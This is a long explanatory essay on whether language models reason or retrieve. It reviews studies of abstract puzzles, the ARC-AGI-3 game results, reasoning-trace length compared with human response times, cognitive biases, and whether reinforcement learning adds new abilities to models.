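Apple's puzzles come with explicit rules, so they can't show whether a model picks up the right concept from examples. Mitchell's group studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 small visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are variations on simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

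Reasoning models have since done far better on puzzles of this kind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines whether they use the intended concepts or accidental regularities in the examples. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, whatever their size, shape or colour. If those objects all happened to be red in the examples, a model that removed everything red would fit the examples perfectly, and it would get full marks if they were red in the test grid too. According to Quanta Magazine, the study found that reasoning models can do very well on the benchmark by relying on such "surface-level" shortcuts.

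This finding weakens any argument that a high score shows a model understands the concept. It gives less support to the claim that the models retrieve stored answers, because finding a regularity in new examples is already a form of generalisation. The shortcut isn't a logical error, since both rules fit the examples the model has seen. People prefer the rule about position partly because they have learned from experience which regularities usually matter.

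The strongest test would be to change the puzzle so that the two rules give different answers, for instance by making the middle object red and the others blue. Asking the model for its rule is less reliable, since the rule in its reply may not be the one it applied.

### A model trained on letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids the uncertainty about training data by testing models trained from scratch, so the researchers know exactly which problems are unfamiliar. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that breaks down when a problem differs from the training data in task, length or format.

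The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains the method with a simplified example. If a marker M1 means "move each letter forward by one", A B C D followed by M1 becomes B C D E, and two markers in a row give C D E F. The model learns to write the intermediate line as its chain of thought. The researchers then tested it on combinations of operations it hadn't seen together, on slightly longer sequences, and on small changes of format, such as an extra meaningless token. All of these caused errors. When a combination was new, the model tended to produce a similar one from its training data. A little extra training fixed each failure, but only for the pattern it covered.

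Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that these results show little about real reasoning models. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too few for reasoning to appear. It had no natural language, so it couldn't write "wait" and try something else. The task also required no choices, since each marker called for one fixed operation. He adds that people rely on templates and struggle outside their field too, but the study doesn't compare its model with people.

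The objection about size is the strongest. Training a tiny network on only a few operations does little to make it learn how to combine operations in general, while a large model has been trained on an enormous number of combinations. The comparison with people helps Goedecke less than he thinks. Someone who knows how to move letters forward and how to reverse a word can do one after the other, even if she has never seen them combined. If a large model couldn't do that, it would be a real weakness.

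His distinction between reasoning and computation also creates a problem for critics of Apple. The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed procedure too, so by his standard failing to complete it isn't a failure of reasoning, but completing it wouldn't be evidence of reasoning either. The letter experiment is most useful as an example of failure to generalise. It shows that a chain of thought doesn't by itself produce a general procedure, but it doesn't show whether broader training would.

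*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly interprets Apple's results as showing that even reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution. But nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that distribution contains. A written solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi may be unusually long, even though the method is very familiar.

### New mathematics

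A model is much less likely to have memorised the answer to a problem from mathematical research. The unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. If all sides are one unit long, the four corners of a square give four such pairs, and the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. The difficulty is finding how fast the largest possible number grows with n.

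The model had no finished solution to copy, but it may have recombined known techniques, so the proof doesn't exclude approximate retrieval. A proof is harder to get right by a shortcut than a visual puzzle, since every step has to hold and mathematicians can check it. But one proof doesn't show how reliable the model is, because estimating a success rate requires knowing how many attempts on other open problems failed.

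Quanta Magazine also mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Rediscovery is weaker evidence than a new result, because the old solution may have been in the training data. If ordinary software guides or checks a model's work, as Lean does in DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, the result is an achievement of the model and the software together.

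A benchmark gives a better idea of reliability. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. Although the figure is OpenAI's own, such a score would be very hard to explain if models could only repeat solutions to familiar problems. However, FrontierMath checks only final answers, and a benchmark like this would have given full marks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unjustified answer to the Putnam problem. High scores across many difficult problems are unlikely to come mainly from lucky guesses, but they don't show that every solution was sound.

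Success in mathematics, where developers can train models against checkable answers, is also compatible with much weaker reasoning in fields where they can't.

### New games

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems more directly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan efficient actions.

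ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed at unfamiliar games. One game depended on a mirror effect, which GPT-5.5 named but didn't act on. Instead, it kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 invented a false theory about a progress timer and wasted its opening moves on it. GPT-5.5's behaviour in particular is what one would expect from a system that tries to match new situations to familiar ones.

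GPT-6 Astra did much better, but its score depends heavily on the harness around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses.

| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning state, plus a compacted version of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

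The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so its scores are the ones to compare. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. Context management had already helped Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

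ARC Prize describes the adapter as helping the model keep and reuse its earlier work. Nothing in the description suggests that it contains the rules of any game, so the higher score doesn't mean that the adapter solved the games. A person would also find an unfamiliar game harder if she lost her earlier work between moves. The 99.9% therefore seems a fair measure of what Astra can do with its own form of memory. Its score drops to 62.7% when it has to choose what to write down.

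TNW also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% when it used the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests that long traces weren't essential, and that remembering earlier actions and their results mattered more. But according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra rejects the "none" setting, so it isn't clear what the setting did in this test. Even without a separate trace, a model playing the game works in several steps, because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

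Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so blind trial and error is unlikely to explain its results. ARC Prize reports that the model described the games as compact sets of logical rules, in its own shorthand. These descriptions may leave out some of what led to its actions, but a player following a false rule usually needs extra moves, so Astra's efficiency is some evidence that the rules were right.

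These results are strong evidence against the idea that models can solve only problems close to ones whose answers they have seen. Related experience may still have helped. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used for these scores, but OpenAI could have trained Astra on many other games that reward exploration and rule-finding. People also bring years of experience with games and puzzles to the test. A harder test for both people and models would change a game's rules halfway through and measure how quickly the player abandons the old ones.

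## Do models and people think alike?

A model can win an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people and still play it in a way that no person would, so scores alone can't show whether models and people think alike. Researchers also compare the wrong answers each gives, the problems that take each longer, and the tasks on which deliberation helps or hurts. They should compare a model's immediate answers with fast human thinking and its written reasoning with slow human thinking.

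### Intuitive errors that came and went

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 200 questions designed to make a wrong answer tempting. They also gave 455 people four of the questions each. The set included 150 variations on the cognitive reflection test. Some reworked the bat-and-ball puzzle, some reworked the puzzle about machines and widgets, and the rest were about something that keeps doubling. In one of these, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

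| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the questions. Even curie's right answers look accidental, because nearly all were on the widget problems, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the correct answer. Davinci-003, the strongest GPT-3 model, understood the questions well enough to be misled by them, and it was misled more often than people were. The ChatGPT models that followed largely avoided these errors.

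The other 50 questions were semantic illusions, which hide a false assumption. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. A model's answer counted as an intuitive error only if the model gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately. Davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of these questions and people did so in 64%, while ChatGPT-4 identified it in 88%.

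Written reasoning explains part of the change. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps without being asked. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the reflection problems, davinci-003's right answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%. But its other errors rose from 15% to 43%, so deliberation often replaced a humanlike mistake with a different one. Answers given without written reasoning had also improved. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% right, compared with 95% when it could write out its reasoning.

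Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the models' tempting but wrong answers must come from a process like System 1, because these models can't deliberate without writing. This is reasonable if "System 1" means only answering without written steps, but it doesn't show that the process resembles human intuition. Later models also no longer made the same errors when they answered immediately.

The 2024 study *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found less resemblance between models and people. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce. GPT-3.5 gave the largest share of humanlike biased answers, at 21.7% of its responses. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gave a humanlike answer, right or wrong, only 8.3% of the time. The resemblance between models' errors and people's evidently depends a good deal on the model and the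 tasks.

### The contamination worry

A model may have met a psychological test in its training data, along with the solution. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore wrote new questions, but new numbers and objects don't solve the problem completely. Every puzzle of the bat-and-ball type has the same solution:

cheaper item = (total price − price difference) / 2

Davinci-003 solved none of these puzzles at first, but it solved 78% when its prompt included 30 solved examples. On the doubling problems, seven examples raised its accuracy from 12% to 92%. A model trained on enough similar puzzles could have learned the same formulas, and the researchers concede that this may explain ChatGPT's success. They think this explanation is less likely for the semantic illusions, which vary much more. However, human raters helped train ChatGPT, and they may have rewarded answers that corrected a user's false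 assumption.

Contamination can produce humanlike errors as well as right answers. Articles about the bat-and-ball puzzle say that most people answer 10 cents, and people who fall for such puzzles post their wrong answers online. A model might repeat the right or wrong answer from its training text, so neither success nor failure on a famous puzzle reveals much about how it thinks.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Wason's card task in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did significantly better than a human control group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. Yet on questions about word frequency, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The study suggests that the models may be good at following rules and worse at estimating.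 But the card task has been a textbook example for decades, which makes the high scores hard to interpret.

### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that believable content also sways language models across many syllogisms, simple inferences and versions of the card task. Like people, the models generally did better when the logical answer was also the believable one.

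Training on text can explain a tendency of this kind, though one memorised answer can't. A model learns to give high probability to sentences that resemble what people write, and people mostly write things they believe. The model is therefore likely to produce "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" whether or not it follows from the premises. Human belief bias may similarly come from long experience of what tends to be true. But in people the bias also grows under time pressure or during a second task. The matching test for a model is whether its bias shrinks when it can write out its reasoning.

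### Response times and trace lengths

Reasoning models write more when problems are harder, much as people take longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared human response times with the number of tokens in a model's trace to check whether the same problems are hard for both. MIT News reported that the problems that need the most processing from the models are the ones people take their time over.

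*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main figures, comparing the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with people's response times on seven kinds of task. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how long people take (0.57 squared is about 0.32). Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven averages, and two measures can easily correlate that strongly if both are low for simple arithmetic and high for long puzzles.

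Vankov and colleagues objected that reasoning models write lengthy traces even for 2 + 2, so trace length might just reflect style. Hu and Wang tested this objection with two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In arithmetic, the models wrote more for the harder version of a problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, but some harder versions were also longer to read because they had three numbers instead of two. Carrying is a better test because 27 + 15 and 21 + 15 are equally long, but only the first requires it. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model's traces showed the same difference, which a general habit of writing a lot wouldn't explain. The smaller model's traces didn't show it reliably.

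Hu and Wang also claim that the match with people doesn't depend on reasoning effort, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlations were almost identical at low, medium and high effort, but on arithmetic the setting hardly changed the length of the traces. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. They infer that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only imposes an upper limit. That may be true for these fairly easy tasks but not for harder ones.

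Models probably didn't copy this pattern directly from people, since writers rarely record how long they hesitated over a sum. An earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this. The average correlation with the time people took was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 0.34 for student models that had learned to imitate their traces, although the students' traces were still long and looked much the same. Student models in such experiments are often smaller, which might explain part of the drop.

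Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extends the comparison to finding the best explanation for some evidence. The difficulty of these problems doesn't follow from their logical form, so a model has fewer superficial cues about how much to write. Arthur again finds that models' effort partly matches people's, and that models and people tend to make similar errors. The match improved in all three models when they could explore several lines of reasoning.

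### When deliberation hurts

If a model's chain of thought resembles slow thinking in people, it should hurt performance on the same tasks. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). People can learn from examples to recognise strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, but they may do worse if they try to put the rules into words. Chain of thought lowered models' accuracy on this kind of task too. On some other tasks where deliberation hurts people, it didn't hurt the models. This makes sense where the harm comes from limited human working memory, because a model can reread everything it has written.

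Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, created the two styles of thinking by training. For each of ten common mental shortcuts, cognitive scientists wrote a sample question with an intuitive and an analytical answer. From these samples, GPT-4o generated a set of 2,000 questions with both kinds of answer, and the experts checked the set and revised about a fifth of the answers. GPT-4o also evened out the lengths of the two kinds. The researchers then trained some versions of two small open models to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the analytical ones. With one training method, the results for Llama 3 on two of the benchmarks were:

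| | Original model | Trained on intuitive answers | Trained on analytical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Ziabari and colleagues compare this to the human trade-off between fast and slow thinking. But intuitive training raised Llama's common-sense scores by at most 2.4 percentage points on any benchmark. With this method, the gap between the two training styles arose mostly because analytical training lowered those scores. The sample answers also followed Kahneman's account of human heuristics, so the likeness to human thinking was built in. The experiment shows that each style suits different tasks, but not that models develop the two styles on their own.

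More reasoning doesn't always help models judge what people believe, either. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave nine models three sets of questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions. Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one set and worse on another. Results were mixed on the third, which includes nested questions such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the ball is. On that set, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% accuracy at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

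Gong and colleagues conclude that slow thinking "collapses" on hard social questions, but their output limit may be a simpler explanation. Where a model allowed it, they limited output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Most of R1's errors on the nested questions came in responses of that length. Some of these responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B did better when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer.

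Halimeh and colleagues based the design of their shopping experiment on a study of human shoppers. Without a nudge, the simulated shoppers chose the target product half the time. When the shop preselected it, they chose it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. When the shop said it had the best customer ratings, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning. Dual-process theory predicts both the fall and the rise, because deliberation should weaken an automatic influence, such as preselection, and strengthen one that gives people something to consider, such as ratings. But the rise is very small, and it isn't clear that people behave this way. Some studies find that people's thinking style affects how easily a nudge sways them, and others find no difference.

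*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more reasoning can make the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, but at a much higher cost. When one option was preselected, GPT-5 cost almost 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. According to the study, this extra spending only raises resistance to nudges to the human level, so agents that reason less are easier to steer than people.

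### Similar success by different routes

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three do so half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased button, which is the only choice that counts.

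An ideal player updates the probability p_k that button k is the biased one after every press:

new p_k = p_k · L_k / Σ_j p_j · L_j

L_k is the probability of seeing the colour that appeared if button k is the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% probability of being biased. If button A shows red, its probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it then shows green, its probability falls to about 11%. The best strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. This strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

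People won about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. To separate the effect of gathering evidence from the effect of using it, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by making the best final choice from the evidence it had gathered. People gathered evidence better than models with extended reasoning did, but used it less well. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons to press and 5.8 through their final choice. The models lost an average of 5.1 points through the buttons they pressed and 2.9 through their final choice.

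The models played in text and the people on a screen, which may have affected the result. Still, every model lost more than people did through its choice of buttons. Extended reasoning mainly improved the final choice, cutting the loss from button choice by 10.9 points and the other loss by only 3.0. Training on human behaviour didn't produce the human strategy either. Centaur, a set of models that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did little better than chance.

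The steps in a model's trace may also be a weaker sign of a correct answer than similar steps in human reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) applies one list of cognitive elements to reasoning by both people and models. The list includes self-monitoring, such as stopping to check one's work, and ways of organising a problem. It finds that these elements predict correct answers better in people than in models.

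### Models in 258 experiments

A single experiment can make models look very human or very alien, depending on the task. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and runs them on 50 models. Most concern everyday judgments, such as who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants, or where a falling object will land. Many have no right answer, so CogGym measures how closely a model's average responses follow people's. De Varda is one of the CogGym researchers, so the less flattering results don't come from a rival group.

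The measure is R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants in half and calculated how well one half predicted the other.

| Experiments using | Best model | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

An R² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. This is a substantial similarity, but people resemble each other much more closely. Larger models came closer to human responses, but once the researchers accounted for size, newer open models were no closer than older ones on text and images. Models have improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning.

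The gap doesn't seem to exist simply because the models are better than people. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Faulty copies of the experiments probably don't explain the gap either. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the average responses matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

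Wu and colleagues also checked for contamination by showing models the experimental materials and asking for the paper's title. Gemini got 29 of 175 titles exactly right. Its recall of a title was not significantly related to how closely it matched people on that experiment. This is reassuring, although a model could have learned from a paper without being able to name it.

CogGym compares models' answers with people's but doesn't compare response times. It tested each model only in its default configuration, so it can't show whether fast or deliberate answers are more like people's. The newest models it tested date from April 2026.

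### What a likeness can prove

Models and people may behave alike because they work alike, but a model may also have learned the behaviour from human writing. For example, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 rated careful deliberation above intuition, as people do, and that their average ratings differed from people's by only about half a point on an 11-point scale. The study attributes this to the text the models learned from. People often write in praise of careful thought, so a model could repeat their opinion without deliberating.

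Human errors also appear in the text models learn from, so a model can share a human bias without sharing the process behind it. A similarity is better evidence of a shared process if the model is unlikely to have learned it from text, as with the extra time people take to carry a digit when adding. But the task itself may explain that similarity, because anything that adds column by column needs an extra step to carry, whether it is a child, a language model or a mechanical adding machine.

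Dujmović made a similar objection to de Varda's conclusions by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel further, but that doesn't mean they move in the same way. In their replies to critics, de Varda and colleagues defend the likeness at the "rational" level, which concerns what a problem demands, but not in the steps that solve it. This claim is much narrower than saying that models think like people, and the evidence supports it fairly well.

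A difference from people doesn't show that a model lacks cognition either. The button game is a good reason to deny that models play as people do, but not to deny that they draw inferences from what they see. Models could be more like Block's intelligent Martians.

Michal Kosinski thinks people apply a double standard to humans and models. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, quotes him asking why we take a behaviour as a sign of understanding in a human but look for another explanation in a model. One answer is that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding in a system trained to imitate human writing. His question is still a fair challenge to anyone who treats every human error as faulty thinking but every machine error as proof of no thinking.

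Researchers can learn more by checking whether a model's internal activity fits an explanation of its behaviour. Guiomar and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. The model's choices suggested that it came to favour A at high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort. Its activations fit this account, moving from the pattern associated with C to the one associated with A only at high effort. This was one example game, and the activations might accompany the choice without causing it. A stronger test would alter the activations during a game to see whether the model chose a different button.

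## Are fast and deliberate modes two processes or one?

Comparing a model's two modes with human fast and slow thinking assumes that people have two kinds of thinking, which some psychologists doubt. If they are right, a model that uses one mechanism for everything may be more like a person than the dual-process picture suggests.

### The doubt about people

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were vague about what a system is and rested on weak evidence. The usual lists of features describe two kinds of thinking only if the features in each list, such as speed and lack of effort, tend to occur together.

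The popular theory sorts processes into two kinds by whether they are intentional, controllable, efficient and conscious. If each feature can be present or absent independently, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible kinds. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that nobody had properly tested whether the features vary together, and that many known processes mix features of both kinds. A practised typist, for example, types intentionally but needs almost no attention to find the keys.

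Evans and Stanovich reply that their theory doesn't require the features to occur together, because it defines deliberate thinking only by its need for working memory. They gave much the same answer to Melnikoff and Bargh in a joint response with Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and Valerie Thompson. This answers the objection but makes the theory a much weaker claim. Any single feature divides mental processes into those that have it and those that don't, and such a division doesn't show that two mechanisms produce it. The best evidence for two types is still that a memory task disrupts some kinds of thinking much more than others.

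De Neys defends dual-process theory, but he has found evidence against another part of the popular picture, that intuition produces the answer 10 cents and only deliberation can reject it. He and his colleagues compared the bat-and-ball puzzle with an easy version, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. People who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version, so they seem to have sensed a problem. In other experiments, he and Bence Bago made people answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern, and then let them think again. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had given it the first time.

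Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber treat reasoning as a kind of intuition. On their account, a person thinks of a reason for a claim and intuitively judges whether it is a good one. An argument is a series of such judgments, and no separate system supervises them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercier and Sperber also hold that the biases people blame on intuition come from reasoning itself.

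In Wason's card task, most people fail to infer that a card without a 3 can't have an A, so they leave the 7 unturned. Yet they commonly use and follow the same kind of inference in arguments, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. That would be odd if people had a general-purpose logical system that they could simply switch on. But Evans and Stanovich could accept that each step of an argument is intuitive and still say that keeping several steps in mind requires working memory. The two sides would then agree on most of the facts and disagree about whether to call an intuitive process with a memory store one system or two.

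### One network, run once or many times

We know that switching thinking on in a language model with both modes changes neither the weights nor the step that produces each token, so the deliberate mode does not use a separate system. The modes could still differ in kind if training had added abilities that the model uses only in its reasoning traces, or if deliberate tasks depended on a part of the network that automatic tasks don't need.

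Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks people may also have a single system that can work in one step or many. He argues in Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, that this would solve the puzzle of how a separate faculty of reason could have evolved from animal instinct. If reasoning is the same kind of inference applied repeatedly to its own results, evolution didn't have to produce a new faculty.

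He doesn't regard slow thinking as especially advanced, either. Bees have to scan shapes bit by bit and take longer over similar ones when mistakes are penalized. A person can pick out the red flowers in a whole field at a glance because a large visual cortex examines many places at once. So a task that is slow for a small brain can be immediate for a large one. Similarly, adding layers to a transformer lets it track longer sequences of moves without writing out intermediate steps.

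Agüera y Arcas also relies on the finding that chatbots make fewer errors on trick questions when they write out their steps. This is weaker support, because ChatGPT-4 avoided most of those errors even in short answers. The transformer does show that one mechanism can produce both quick answers and long deliberations, but it doesn't show whether the brain works that way.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, develop the idea in more detail. They assume that people's brains contain something like a language model, which works by continuing patterns. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, "10 cents" is a short and very probable continuation. The same network can produce a longer continuation that starts with a decision to go step by step, sets out two equations and ends with 5 cents.

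In their theory, one process with a small shared workspace would produce the results of memory load experiments, which are the best evidence for two types of thinking. Each step of a long chain has to occupy the workspace for a moment. A person who is rehearsing digits keeps putting them into the workspace, which interrupts the chain. A short continuation needs the workspace only briefly, so it can still finish.

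They explain the sense of conflict in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible continuations:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If "10 cents" has a probability of 73% and "5 cents" 27%, the entropy is 0.84 bits. If one answer had 99%, it would be only 0.08 bits. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience high entropy as doubt, and that deliberation is a learned habit for resolving it. With enough practice, a sequence of steps can become automatic. For example, someone trained in logic who is told "if it's raining, the ground is wet" and "it's raining" immediately sees that the ground is wet.

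Some critics think dual-process theories have trouble explaining cases where deliberation makes bias worse. In one experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people had to judge from a table of figures whether a gun ban had reduced crime, and those who were good with numbers could more easily explain away a result they didn't like. But this counts only against the popular version of dual-process theory, since Evans and Stanovich never claimed that deliberation leads to the truth.

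The theory also keeps more of the old division than its slogan, "pattern completion is all you need", suggests. Rules that people can state have to be retrieved from memory into the workspace, while unstated ones are built into the network's weights. Leibo and colleagues assign the two to different parts of the brain. Someone who believes in two types of thinking could accept all of this and call the kind that needs retrieval Type 2. Leibo and colleagues also start by assuming that minds work like language models, so their theory can't be used as evidence for that claim.

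### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) started a dispute by arguing that training a model to reason makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't give the model new abilities. If that is right, the deliberate mode is mostly a better use of what the original model could already do, whereas new abilities would mean that the deliberate mode contains something the original model lacked.

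They compared reasoning models with the base models from which developers had trained them, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but worse when k was large. This could happen if, for example, a base model solved each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solved six and never solved the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 60% of the problems and the base model would solve 5% on average. With 100 attempts, the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving any given problem, while the trained model would still solve 60%.

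Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. They conclude that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's traces, can add new reasoning patterns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can also exceed the base model's limits when training presents problems in a planned order.

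Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 82% of the time. The proof was already among the base model's possible outputs, but hardly anyone would have said that the base model could prove the theorem. Allowing more attempts (a larger k) also makes it more likely that one of them reaches the right number by bad reasoning. So the results are good evidence that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but weaker evidence that training can never do more.

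Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to find out what the training changes. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds according to the model's activations, without choosing the kinds in advance. For each kind, they then looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would push that model towards the same behaviour, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.

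Finally, they built a hybrid. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two agree on the next token, nothing happens. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which push the base model gets. The researchers measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage this recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

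These are the results on 500 competition-style mathematics problems for three reasoning models that developers built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
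| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across nine pairs of models and three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers had to push the base model on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two models they examined more closely, choosing the kind of push at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and pushing the base model in random directions made it perform worse than it did with no help.

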